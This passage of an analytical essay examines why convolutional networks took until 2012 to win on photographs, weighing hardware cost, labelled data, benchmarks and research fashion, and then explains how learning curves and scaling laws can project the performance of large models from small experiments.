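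However, LeCun's scene-labelling paper had also reported results on photographs, and the CVPR reviewers dismissed it, so the field didn't always apply Malik's test. But those reviews delayed one paper by only a few months. They help explain the 23-year delay only if years of similar reviews had driven researchers away from the subject, which is hard to check because people who never tried convolutional networks left no rejected papers to count.

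In 2013, LeCun, Bengio and other supporters of deep learning founded ICLR, a conference devoted to the field. Bao and colleagues compared the keywords in its abstracts with those at NIPS and ICML over the next ten years, and found that the older conferences' topics moved towards ICLR's. This may be because reviewers' tastes changed or because authors submitted different papers.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark lets people test a method they neither like nor understand. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces benchmarking in AI to DARPA, the American military research agency. The history draws on archives, 45 interviews and about 90,000 papers from 14 leading publication venues. By the mid-1980s AI had disappointed its funders, and DARPA wanted to see what it was getting for its money. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager, proposed a speech recognition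 competition. Researchers would run their programs on recordings they had not seen, the most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods.

The two entries in the first contest, in 1987, were a program that followed hand-written rules and a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that dated from the 1960s and that linguists had derided as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams were invited. So 25 years before AlexNet, a benchmark had already revived a neglected method that, like convolutional networks, had needed faster computers and more data.

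For convolutional networks, though, benchmarks were an obstacle until 2012. Dotan and Milli illustrate how this can happen with two accuracy curves that cross, because one method does better with little data and the other with a lot. A benchmark of a fixed size shows only which method is ahead at that size. The datasets vision researchers respected, such as Caltech 101 and PASCAL VOC, had too few images to train a large network. Convolutional networks did well on MNIST, but the same researchers regarded it as a toy.

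Koch and Peterson add that over time, beating the best existing score became almost a condition for publishing at the main machine learning conferences. The safe way to do that is to slightly improve whichever method is already winning. A new method that starts a few points behind is hard to publish, even if it would overtake the others with more data. Earlier papers often included learning curves, which plot performance against the number of training examples and can reveal such a method, but tables of final scores gradually replaced them.

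ImageNet changed the situation because it was large enough for a convolutional network to win and because sceptics accepted it as a fair test. But it is awkward evidence for the institutional explanation, because the contest supplied both a scoreboard, which is an institution, and labelled images, which are also a missing ingredient in the compute explanation. Koch and Peterson themselves attribute deep learning's takeover to large datasets and better hardware. They credit benchmarking with preparing the field to recognise the improvement and follow it.

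Dotan and Milli make a stronger claim, that a method's success changes the standard by which people judge it. After ImageNet, they argue, researchers increasingly compared methods using plentiful data and compute, which suit deep learning. Companies then built datasets, chips and software for it, and its lead grew. This account fits the years after 2012 well but the 2012 result less well, because support vector machines had won the same contest in both previous years, and their users had no reason to think the rules favoured neural networks.

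The later version of Koch and Peterson's study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, also puts more weight on how benchmarks and large networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large networks were the most accurate. Nobody could explain well how those networks worked, so they were harder to judge by anything except their scores, and the field relied on benchmarks even more. This discouraged work on methods with other strengths, so a benchmark that brings attention to one neglected method can make it harder for later ones to get noticed.

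Koch and Peterson's paper counts show how suddenly interest in deep learning grew. They searched papers from 1993 to 2018 for keywords belonging to five approaches. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the early 1990s, followed by support vector machines in the middle of the decade and a newer family of Bayesian methods in the 2000s. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while output on the other methods stayed roughly flat. It looks as though one public result changed many researchers' minds. But researchers publish on what interests them, so the counts can't show whether more interest in 2005 would have produced that result sooner.

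Citation data cover a longer period but a different rivalry, between neural networks and symbolic AI, the tradition of explicit rules and logic. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) assembled 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI, and charted the ratio of cited works in the two groups over time. They describe how symbolic researchers long mocked and excluded the neural network camp, and they link its comeback to massive data and greater computing power. Their searches did not cover support vector machines. In the vision research of the 2000s, the main rival to convolutional networks was another learning method, so the ratio does little to explain why that field passed them over.

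### What researchers lost by switching

Bao and colleagues studied the careers of 5,359 people who had published at NIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, following their papers at these two conferences until 2022. For each person and year, a language model trained on scientific papers scored how closely the new papers resembled that person's earlier ones, from 0 to 100. They call this persistence. They measured impact by how a paper's citations ranked among all papers at the same conference in the same year. Their main analysis compares the same researcher in different years and adjusts for the number and standing of co-authors.

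From 2013 onwards, people who stayed closer to their old subject published more papers but received slightly fewer citations for each. Ten extra points of persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. This citation penalty was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew to about 2.8 points by 2022.

For three years after AlexNet appeared in 2012, when the evidence for neural networks was public, the typical researcher who continued with older work lost almost no citations, while one who switched published fewer papers. Before AlexNet, a researcher considering the switch would have had even less reason to make it.

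Bao and colleagues also conclude that previously successful researchers adapted more slowly. Their figures support this mainly for people who published a lot. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about 3.2 points more persistence, whereas a rise of 50 percentile points in citation rank was associated with less than one point. People who worked with long-standing collaborators also changed less. This part of the analysis pools all twenty years, so it shows that researchers tend to continue with whatever has been producing papers, not that eminent people resisted deep learning in particular.

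Even the citation penalty is uncertain. Comparing papers only with others on the same topic shrinks it by about a fifth. In a separate test, Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. The more persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year than their matches, and their citation rank was about one point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample also leaves out researchers who published only at vision conferences, where resistance to convolutional networks lasted longest.

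### Was it a mistake to prefer support vector machines?

LeCun thinks researchers abandoned neural networks for a bad reason. The networks worked very well, he told Mitchell, but the theory was unsatisfactory, so people moved to methods they could analyse more easily. Koch and Peterson quote him comparing this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

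The main reply is that support vector machines were the better choice on the evidence of the time. Koch and Peterson report that the leading families of methods were about equally accurate with the data and computers then available. Neural networks also took more tuning to train. Researchers could therefore have preferred support vector machines because they were easier to use, even if they had no preference for theory.

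Practical experience pointed the same way. *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar et al., 2023) includes an interview with Zachary Lipton, who entered graduate school just before deep learning became dominant. He recalls theorists talking as though the learning algorithm were all of machine learning, while people working in vision and data mining told him that one great hand-made feature was worth far more than any difference between algorithms. Anyone who believed this would choose a dependable classifier and spend their time on features. They were probably right about the classifiers they were comparing, but they missed that an algorithm could learn the features as well.

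LeCun's complaint is strongest for handwriting, where his networks had already worked in a product. In 1998 he had no comparable result for ordinary photographs, and he was working on document compression himself. When he, Hinton and Bengio began promoting neural networks again, even they underestimated what backpropagation could do without help, so it would be unfair to blame outsiders for doing the same.

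But this defence gets weaker with time. Support vector machines were a reasonable choice given the hardware and datasets of 1998, but both were changing. ImageNet was available by 2010, and still no team entered a deep network in its contest that year. Each team may have chosen sensibly, since a familiar method was more likely to do well. But when every team makes the same choice, nobody finds out that the reasons for it no longer hold. A team that chose differently might have produced the result up to two years earlier. To explain much more of the 23 years, supporters of the institutional explanation have to show that someone could have assembled the images and the hardware well before 2010.

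## Finding which shortage held the method back in which years

Each explanation names complements that convolutional networks lacked before 2012, meaning things a method needs from outside itself before it pays off. For recognising photographs, the complements were fast hardware, labelled images, software that could use the hardware, techniques for training large networks, and a group that wanted to try. One way to choose between the explanations is to find out when each complement became available and ask how much earlier the payoff would have come if that one alone had arrived sooner.

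The answers can mislead when two shortages overlap. Suppose a method needs hardware that arrives in 2008 and images that arrive in 2009. If only the hardware had arrived in 1995, the method would have succeeded no sooner. If only the images had, it would have succeeded one year sooner, and if both had, fourteen years sooner. So the assessor also has to ask which shortage people could have ended at the time with money or effort. The binding constraint at a given date is the shortage whose removal would have brought success soonest, allowing for what people would then have done about the remaining shortages.

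### Rerunning the 1989 experiment

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried something like this on the zip-code network of 1989. He rebuilt the network and gave it later techniques and more data, first separately and then together. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, as in 1989. His copy misread 82 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

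| Errors on 2,007 test digits | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 techniques | 82 | 54 |
| Modern techniques | 32 | 24 |

The modern techniques included a newer version of gradient descent, and dropout, which switches off a random share of units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. They almost quadrupled the training time, which would have risen from three days to nearly 12 on the 1989 workstation. The largest single improvement, from 72 errors to 43, came when Karpathy shifted the training images by up to a pixel and trained for longer. Shifting makes new examples out of old ones, so the techniques partly substituted for extra data. This helps explain why techniques alone removed 50 errors and extra data alone removed 28, but the two together removed only 58.

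For reading digits, knowledge was scarcer than hardware in 1989, because the Bell Labs group could have done a 12-day training run. The result of 32 errors is slightly optimistic, since Karpathy chose his changes while watching the test errors. Chance can't explain the drop from 82 errors to 32, though it may account for part of the smaller drop from 32 to 24.

It is less clear that anyone could have had that knowledge much sooner. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, dates the simpler unit function that Karpathy used to 1969 and lists a forerunner of dropout among work of the 1980s and 1990s. So some of the ideas existed, but discovering which ones helped takes many training runs. A single workstation that needs three days per run can do about 120 runs a year. Karpathy's laptop needed 90 seconds per run, so it could do nearly a thousand a day. Faster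 hardware therefore also helps researchers discover useful techniques sooner.

People who gave up on neural networks often couldn't tell which shortage had stopped them. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reproduces Peter Norvig's recollection of building a neural network with fellow graduate students at Berkeley in the early 1980s, after hearing Hinton speak. It handled toy problems, but on the first real problem it ran for two days without settling on an answer, and they went back to writing knowledge into programs by hand. Norvig blames the computers and guesses that a modern one would have finished in five seconds. He may be right, but a programming mistake or bad starting weights could also have kept the network from settling on an answer.

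Results on digits can't show what held back the recognition of photographs. Each of Karpathy's images consists of 256 numbers and belongs to one of ten classes. AlexNet took in about 590 times as many numbers per image and chose among 1,000 classes. Karpathy concluded that if he had been working in 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. Working out how much bigger, and when someone could have bought it, requires a different calculation.

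### Moving AlexNet's training run back in time

AlexNet took about six days to train in 2012. If the computing speed a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same run on equally expensive equipment would have taken 6 × 2^((2012 − y)/2) days in year y. That is 24 days in 2008, 48 in 2006, 192 in 2002 and 768, or more than two years, in 1998.

This assumes the same network, images, program and budget in every year, steady progress in hardware, and enough memory. Memory was a problem, because each of the Toronto group's two cards had three gigabytes, while a good card in 2008 had only one. The formula also covers only one run, but developing a new method takes many.

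The doubling time is uncertain too. In *Trends in GPU price-performance*, the research group Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or every 2.07 years for GPUs typically used in machine learning. Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips from 2023 to 2025.

Researchers who trained neural networks at the time thought progress had been faster. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that computing power per euro grew 100 to 1,000 times per decade, which means it doubled every 12 to 18 months. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) compared processor speeds without accounting for price, and put desktop processors of 2011 at more than 60,000 times the speed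 of those of 1991, which means speed doubled about every 15 months.

| Doubling time | Days in 2008 | Days in 2006 | Days in 2002 | Days in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 55 | 167 | 1,536 | 14,115 |
| 18 months | 38 | 96 | 610 | 3,870 |
| 2 years | 24 | 48 | 192 | 768 |
| 2.5 years | 18 | 32 | 96 | 291 |

At Microsoft in 2005, training a handwriting recogniser took one to three weeks or more, which researchers there called a major bottleneck. If a month is about the limit for one run, AlexNet became practical around 2006 at the slowest rate in the table, 2007 at the two-year rate, and around 2009 at the fastest.

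The estimates in the 1998 column are much less certain. Training AlexNet in 1998 would have taken under ten months assuming the slowest rate, and 39 years assuming the fastest.

### Graphics cards were hard to use before 2007

Very few people could have used a 2006 GPU for a neural network, which the calculation so far ignores by treating it as a slower version of a 2012 GPU. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) describe how they ran neural networks on GPUs at Microsoft. Cards cost only $200 to $500, but they were built to draw triangles. The researchers stored numbers as the colour values of pixels and made the card calculate by drawing rectangles, using small programs written in instructions close to machine code. Neighbouring pixels couldn't exchange results while the card was drawing, so even adding up a unit's inputs took several passes.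 A two-layer network needed about twenty of these programs.

Training on a graphics card was at most 3.3 times as fast as on a CPU, and for the smallest network the CPU was faster when it used a good mathematics library. On one manufacturer's card, rounding errors doubled the trained network's error rate.

Steinkraus and his co-authors thought neural networks suited graphics cards particularly well. They also considered support vector machines and several other popular methods, but rejected them because those methods access memory too often. They warned that building dedicated machine-learning hardware "typically ends up in disaster", which one of them had seen happen with analog chips, reprogrammable chips and parallel computers. That experience is evidence against the idea that a sponsor in the 1990s could simply have paid for suitable chips.

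A year later, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, ran convolutional networks on a GPU and made them 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast. They also turned each layer's work into one large matrix multiplication, which alone made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on an ordinary CPU, so the GPU itself contributed little.

Then Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, released CUDA, which let people program its cards in a language similar to C. The company announced it in late 2006, and the first version came out in 2007. Much larger speed-ups followed:

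- Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data, 12 to 72 times as fast as on a dual-core CPU. A network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. Earlier ones in their survey had 1.6 to 3.8 million.
- Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, reported a factor of 95 to 115 for convolutional networks, compared with a program using one CPU core.
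- Cireşan and colleagues gained a factor of 40 in 2010 with an ordinary fully connected network.
- Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, gained a factor of 10 to 60 with convolutional networks, and the largest networks gained the most. One pass through the training images took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours.

These figures allow a correction if we assume that a usable GPU had a 50-fold advantage over a CPU of the same year and similar price, but only a 4-fold advantage in 2006. At the two-year doubling rate, AlexNet then takes 48 × 50/4 = 600 days to train in 2006. In 2002 and 1998, when the CPU was the only realistic choice, training loses the full 50-fold advantage and takes 26 years and 105 years respectively.

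The correction may be too large, because a single CPU core running plain code is a weak baseline. Raina and his co-authors compared their graphics card with two CPU cores running a well-tuned library. On a network whose units each looked at one patch of the image, the card was only about 10 times as fast. That network was closer to a convolutional network than their others, though it didn't share weights. With a factor of 10, training AlexNet would have taken about 21 years in 1998 and 5 years in 2002, both of which are impractical.

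The 1989 experiment provides a rough check. The zip-code network did about 64,000 multiplications per image and processed about 168,000 images in training, counting repeats. AlexNet did about 700 million per image and processed about 108 million images. AlexNet therefore needed about seven million times as many multiplications, well above the crude estimate of one million from parameters and images. Training AlexNet would have taken about 21 million days on the workstation that trained the zip-code network in three days. The formula gives 17,000 days without the correction and 870,000 with the factor of 50, so even the corrected times for the 1990s may be too short.

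Using many CPUs might have shortened these times, but Cireşan and his co-authors explained in 2010 that communication delays between computers made it hard to split this kind of training across a cluster. Google did not train its network on 16,000 cores until 2012, when two gaming cards were enough to train AlexNet.

### By 2009 the hardware was ready

In December 2009, Scherer and Behnke wrote that it remained "a largely unexplored question" whether convolutional networks could categorise objects in high-resolution photographs. Their measurements suggest they could have tried it. One of their largest networks took inputs of 512 by 512 pixels, and each training step needed 34.1 milliseconds per image on one GPU. AlexNet later made about 90 passes through 1.2 million images. At Scherer and Behnke's speed, that would take 43 days on one GPU, compared with almost 13 years on their CPU. They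 had built two desktop machines with eight GPUs each and planned to move on to natural images, and ImageNet had come out that year.

Their network had fewer feature maps than AlexNet and performed unimpressively. On NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, it misclassified 8.6% of the test images, while Behnke and a different co-author reached 2.87% with another network the same year. So speed didn't guarantee a good network, and the techniques still needed work.

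Cireşan's group, at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, did much of that work over the next two years. Its 2010 network had 12 million weights and took almost five days to train on a graphics card, compared with about six months without one. The group's January 2011 program was more important for photographs. Earlier GPU programs for convolutional networks had fixed the design to suit the card, but this one let the researchers vary the number and size of the layers. It set records with error rates of 2.53% on NORB and 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs 32 pixels square. The group used backpropagation alone, without first training the layers on unlabelled data.

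By February 2012 the group was averaging the predictions of several networks. Their error rate on CIFAR-10 was 11.21%, down from a previous best of 18.50%. On a benmark of German traffic signs, the networks misclassified 0.54% of the images, about half the human error rate and a third of the next-best program's. The most telling result was on Chinese characters, where Cireşan and colleagues trained on 938,679 labelled images in 3,755 classes, nearly as many images as the ImageNet contest offered and more classes. Their network had an error rate of 6.5%, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method, which relied on designed features. Without a GPU the training would have taken more than a year.

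A convolutional network had beaten designed features on almost a million labelled images some months before AlexNet did. The images were small pictures of handwriting, so someone who distrusted results on digits had reason to distrust this result too. That objection didn't apply to CIFAR-10, which contained tiny photographs of animals and vehicles.

### How early could someone have had the photographs?

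Understanding AI argues that LeCun couldn't have trained AlexNet in the 1990s even on a supercomputer, because collecting the images would have been hugely expensive before Google and Mechanical Turk. The part about Google is convincing, because without web search there was no cheap supply of varied photographs.

Mechanical Turk may have been less essential. Li and Deng estimated that hired undergraduates would have taken 18 years. If that estimate refers to the final 14 million images, the same workers could have finished a tenth as many, roughly the size of the contest set, in about two years. A well-funded group could therefore have built a large enough dataset a few years after image search appeared in the early 2000s. This is optimistic because it ignores the work of designing the categories and finding out by trial how to check the labels.

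But hardly anyone wanted such a dataset. Li has said that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", and a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far. Supporters of neural networks were not collecting millions of photographs either. NORB, which LeCun's group published in 2004, had 24,300 stereo pairs for training, but they showed only five different toys in each class. The images therefore arrived late partly because of what researchers believed, and the delay is evidence for the institutional explanation as well as the compute explanation.

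### Dividing up the 23 years

Before about 2007, both hardware and photographs were in short supply, but hardware was the binding constraint because it was harder to obtain. With the GPUs of 2012, the Bell Labs group would have had a strong reason in 1998 to start collecting photographs, and might have had enough by the mid-2000s. If they had been given ImageNet instead, they would still have had to wait for a machine that could train on it.

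More attention to neural networks in the 1990s could have improved techniques and produced a dataset sooner, but unless it also produced better chips, it could hardly have moved the photograph result to before 2007. LeCun may have been right that researchers dropped the method for bad reasons. Liu also cites an interviewer who recalled the machine-learning researcher Daphne Koller saying, around 2003, that neural networks were the best handwriting readers but too ad hoc to focus on. Even if she and others had thought differently, AlexNet would have taken years to train on the machines of 2003.

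Hardware therefore accounts for about 18 to 20 of the 23 years, ending between 2007 and 2009. Data, software, techniques and attention could explain the other three to five years, but their shares are harder to estimate. ImageNet became available in 2009 and its contest began in 2010, so waiting for photographs explains one to three years, depending on when the hardware was ready. Software explains less, since Scherer and Behnke had working GPU code in 2009. For the remaining two years or so, a team could have entered a convolutional network in the contest, but none did.

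Even Hinton's group, which eventually won, was slow to do it. According to Understanding AI, the group trained a speech recogniser with CUDA in 2009, and Hinton told a conference of about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company refused. Downloads of CUDA peaked that year and fell for the next three. The last two years were still partly useful, because Hinton's group was developing dropout, which AlexNet relied on. A network entered in 2010 would probably have won by less or needed more training images.

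The estimate of 18 to 20 years could be somewhat too high. Even as a single network, AlexNet beat the runner-up by eight percentage points, so a smaller network might also have won. By the corrected estimate, a network that needed a quarter of the computation would have taken about 150 days to train in 2006. A determined group might have accepted that, which would add a year or so to the share of the delay that institutions could explain. A much earlier win would have required better hardware for neural networks in the 1990s, and the attempts to build it that Steinkraus and his co-authors described went badly.

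| Period | Binding constraint | Main evidence | Explanation it favours | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–1998 | Hardware | AlexNet would have taken about two years to train in 1998 by the simple estimate, and 21 to 105 years after correcting for GPUs | Compute | High |
| 1999–2006 | Hardware, with photographs also scarce | Early GPU programs gained a factor of only about 3 to 4, and AlexNet would have taken about 600 days in 2006 | Compute | Fairly high, since a smaller network might have been enough near the end |
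| 2007–2009 | Labelled photographs, once the hardware was ready | GPUs could train large networks in weeks, but ImageNet came out only in 2009 | Both, because a group could have collected photographs earlier | Moderate |
| 2010–2012 | Attention, and to a lesser extent techniques | No team entered a deep network in the 2010 contest, while GPU-trained networks were setting records on smaller images | Institutional | Moderate, because dropout was still new in 2012 |

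## Projecting learning curves from small experiments

Nobody in the 1990s could have trained a network the size of AlexNet, but a workstation was enough to train a small one. If error falls in a regular way as the training set grows, a few small experiments can indicate the result of a large one. Researchers at Bell Labs worked out how to make such projections in 1993.

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) had too many candidate classifiers to train them all on a large database. In *Learning Curves*, they objected to training every candidate on a small part of the data and keeping the one with the lowest error, because the ranking might change with more data. They illustrated this with a sketch of three classifiers, in which the best at 10,000 examples was no longer the best beyond 15,000. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the co-authors, bet two years later that neural networks would not survive.

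### How the 1993 method works

A learning curve usually shows only the test error, which is the error rate on new examples. The Bell Labs method also uses the training error, the share of its own training examples that a classifier still gets wrong. With few examples, a classifier can fit nearly all of them, so its training error is low and its test error high. As examples are harder to fit in large numbers, the training error rises while the test error falls. Cortes and colleagues modelled the two as approaching the same value from opposite sides:

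```
test error     = a + b/l^α
training error = a − b/l^α
```

Here l is the number of training examples and a is the error that the classifier would approach with unlimited data. The term b/l^α is the extra error caused by too little data, and α controls how quickly it shrinks. Halving the extra error takes twice as many examples if α is 1 and four times as many if α is 1/2.

Adding the two errors gives 2a, whatever the value of l. Subtracting them gives 2b/l^α, the same kind of formula as LeCun's 1998 rule of thumb for the gap between the errors. The logarithm of this difference is log(2b) − α log(l), so a plot against log(l) is a straight line whose slope gives α and whose height gives b. The method has four steps:

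1. Train the classifier on several medium-sized sets of examples, and measure both errors each time.
2. Plot the logarithm of the sum and the logarithm of the difference against the logarithm of l.
3. Fit a straight line to each set of points, and read off a, b and α.
4. Put the size of the full database into the formula for the test error.

Using the same b for both errors is only a convenience. If the two errors approach a with different values of b, their difference still forms a straight line, and a weighted sum replaces the simple sum. The formula also had some support from theory, as calculations for simple classifiers with many weights gave the same shape, with α between 1/2 and 1.

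Cortes and colleagues first tried the method on linear classifiers that had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Results from training on at most 2,560 examples predicted the errors from training on much larger sets very accurately. A small fully connected network also produced the expected straight lines.

They then applied the method to two convolutional networks, LeNet and a new version with extra feature maps. The full database had 60,000 handwritten digits, and training the new network on all of them would take three weeks. After 12,000 digits it was obvious that the new network would be more accurate, but not by how much. From results at three training sizes, they predicted that its error at 60,000 would be less than half the old network's. They judged this improvement worth three weeks of computing, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

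### A method that starts behind and wins

An invented example shows why a single comparison can mislead. Suppose two methods both have α = 1. Method A has a = 0.040 and b = 20, so it learns quickly but soon stops improving. Method B has a = 0.025 and b = 220, so it needs more data but ends up better.

| Training examples | Test error of A | Test error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
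| 20,000 | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| 60,000 | 4.0% | 2.9% |

The curves cross where 0.040 + 20/l = 0.025 + 220/l. That simplifies to 0.015 = 200/l, so l is about 13,300. Anyone who tested both methods on 10,000 examples and kept the better one would have had 4.0% error at 60,000 examples instead of 2.9%.

In practice the researcher sees only the errors. At 10,000 examples, B has a test error of 4.7% and a training error of 0.3%. At 20,000, they are 3.6% and 1.4%. Both pairs add up to 5.0%, so a is 2.5%. Doubling the data halved the difference between the two errors from 4.4% to 2.2%, so α is 1, and b is 0.044 × 10,000 / 2 = 220. The predicted test error at 60,000 is 0.025 + 220/60,000, or 2.9%.

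By 20,000 examples B is ahead, so a plain comparison at that size would also have picked it. But the projection can also pick B before it takes the lead. At 12,000 examples B still trails slightly, with a test error of 4.3% and a training error of 0.7%. Exact measurements at 10,000 and 12,000 examples would give the same a, b and α.

Real measurements contain chance error. If B's test error at 20,000 had been 3.8%, the same steps would have given α = 0.87 and b = 69. Although b would have been very different, the predicted error at 60,000 would have risen only to 3.0%.

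The formula also gives the amount of data needed to reach a target error rate. For B to reach 2.7%, 220/l must equal 0.002, so l must be 110,000 examples. No amount of data would get B below 2.5%. A forecaster who knows how fast labelled data is getting cheaper could roughly estimate when 110,000 examples will become affordable.

### Why it didn't settle the matter in the 1990s

The 1993 trial compared two LeNets, but a funder choosing between convolutional networks and support vector machines needed learning curves for both methods on the same images. Cortes and Vapnik were unusually well placed to produce them because they knew both methods first-hand.

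The trial also covered only digits. Cortes and colleagues noticed that harder tasks had both a higher a and a smaller α, so learning was slower and levelled off at a higher error. Photographs were much harder than digits, so using an α measured on digits would probably have underestimated how many training photographs were needed.

Measuring α on photographs would also have been difficult, because Caltech 101 had only about 90 images per category. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) describes a large study of deep networks by Hestness and colleagues. In that study, networks trained on small datasets did little better than guess, and the regular decline in error didn't appear. A convolutional network might have looked hopeless on Caltech 101 at every training set size the collection allowed.

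The method's most serious limitation was that it varied the amount of data but not the network. Each curve has its own a, which depends on how much that network can represent. Projecting the LeNet of 1993 to a million photographs would have shown where that small network stopped improving, not what a network the size of AlexNet could do. In the trial, adding feature maps had cut the error by more than half, which hinted that network size mattered. Estimating what a much larger network could do would have required training a series of networks of increasing size, each on enough data.

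A good learning curve in 1995 was therefore a sound reason to spend another three weeks on digit recognition, but only weak evidence about how the method would perform on photographs.

### How often the ranking changes

The learning curves of simpler methods often cross. Viering and Loog review a comparison of logistic regression, which draws one flat boundary between classes, with decision trees, which divide the data by a series of yes-or-no tests. The curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, and the trees did better with more data. In another comparison, between logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, the curves crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. Researchers had studied the effect since the 1970s, so it was already known in 1993.

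But a few papers found no crossings. Viering and Loog report that the researchers who compared logistic regression with decision trees suspected that the datasets in one of these papers were too small to reach the crossing point. Hestness and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss because they cover translation, language, images and speech. In their fits, α depended mostly on the task, while the choice of network mainly changed b. If two methods have the same a and α, whichever is better at one dataset size is better at every size, so a single small test is enough to choose between them.

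Later work on language models tested this over a much wider range. Researchers usually judge such a model by its loss, which is higher when the model gave the actual next token (a word or part of a word) a lower probability. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. The loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute increased. The power-law exponent for compute was only about 0.05, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

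They also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for text before transformers. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, so a comparison on short passages would have found no difference between them.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten designs in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, training more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. One design, the Evolved Transformer, came from an automated search. The table gives scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, where higher scores are better.

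| Model size | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The new design led at the two smallest sizes and trailed at the other three. Its lead was less than a point, which could be chance, but its deficit was larger. The standard transformer improved the fastest of all ten designs as compute increased, although it wasn't the best at every size.

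Convolution, which had done so well on photographs, scaled poorly on text. A convolutional model's loss was close to the transformer's at the smallest size (2.50 against 2.47) but much higher at the largest (1.75 against 1.49). So evidence that a method scales well on one kind of data may not apply to another. However, Tay and colleagues trained every design with much the same recipe, one developed for a standard transformer, and this may have worsened the results of some of the others.

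Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs with up to 29 million parameters, tuning each design separately. They compared excess loss, which is the loss above the lowest that any model could reach on that text. Excess loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.093 for transformers and compute^−0.067 for LSTMs. To match an LSTM, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to the LSTM's compute^0.72, where 0.72 is 0.067/0.093. The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute at equal loss grows as the LSTM's compute^0.28, or by a factor of about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

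To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. These exponents are inconsistent with the view that the choice of network changes only b. But the transformer was ahead throughout the tested range, so someone running a small experiment would have picked the right method and underestimated its advantage.

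Most improvements behaved more as Hestness and colleagues would have expected. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later refinements from their transformer, the exponent changed only from −0.093 to −0.089. They argue that a few changes produce the large gains that grow with scale, while the many small refinements help about equally at every size.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, explains that one experiment is enough to measure a gain that stays constant, but a gain that varies with scale needs experiments at several sizes. Nobody knows in advance which kind of gain a new method offers. Estimates differ even for mixture-of-experts models, a widely used design that runs only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold saving in compute, while Forethought cites two papers that found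 7-fold and 20-fold savings that grew with scale.

Some methods become less useful as compute increases. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering low-quality text out of the training data helped when compute was scarce but did harm when it was plentiful. A small experiment would have overstated that method's value. Forethought also argues that more compute makes a method easier to notice if its advantage grows with scale, because even a poor implementation will then beat the old method. AlexNet is an example, as its margin in 2012 was wide enough to see without a careful comparison.

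### A current version of the method

In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a public platform for testing new language-model designs. They complain that academic papers often compare designs at a single small size, because compute is scarce and baselines are inconsistent. They train each new design at five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations, and fit a curve to the losses. They count a design as an improvement if its curve lies below those of existing designs somewhere along that range. Promising designs then get a longer test with a billion parameters.

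To check the projections, they fitted curves for two established designs, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, and then trained four larger models without refitting the curves. The largest used about ten times as much compute as any model in the fit. All four predictions were within 0.5% of the measured loss. Between two of these runs, 2.2 times as much compute lowered the loss by 3.3%. At that rate, an error of 0.5% is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about an eighth, which is small compared with the advantages Gundlach and colleagues measured.

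This is much better evidence for projection than the single LeNet trial. However, both designs were mature and researchers already knew how to train them, which is seldom true of a neglected method.

### How projections go wrong

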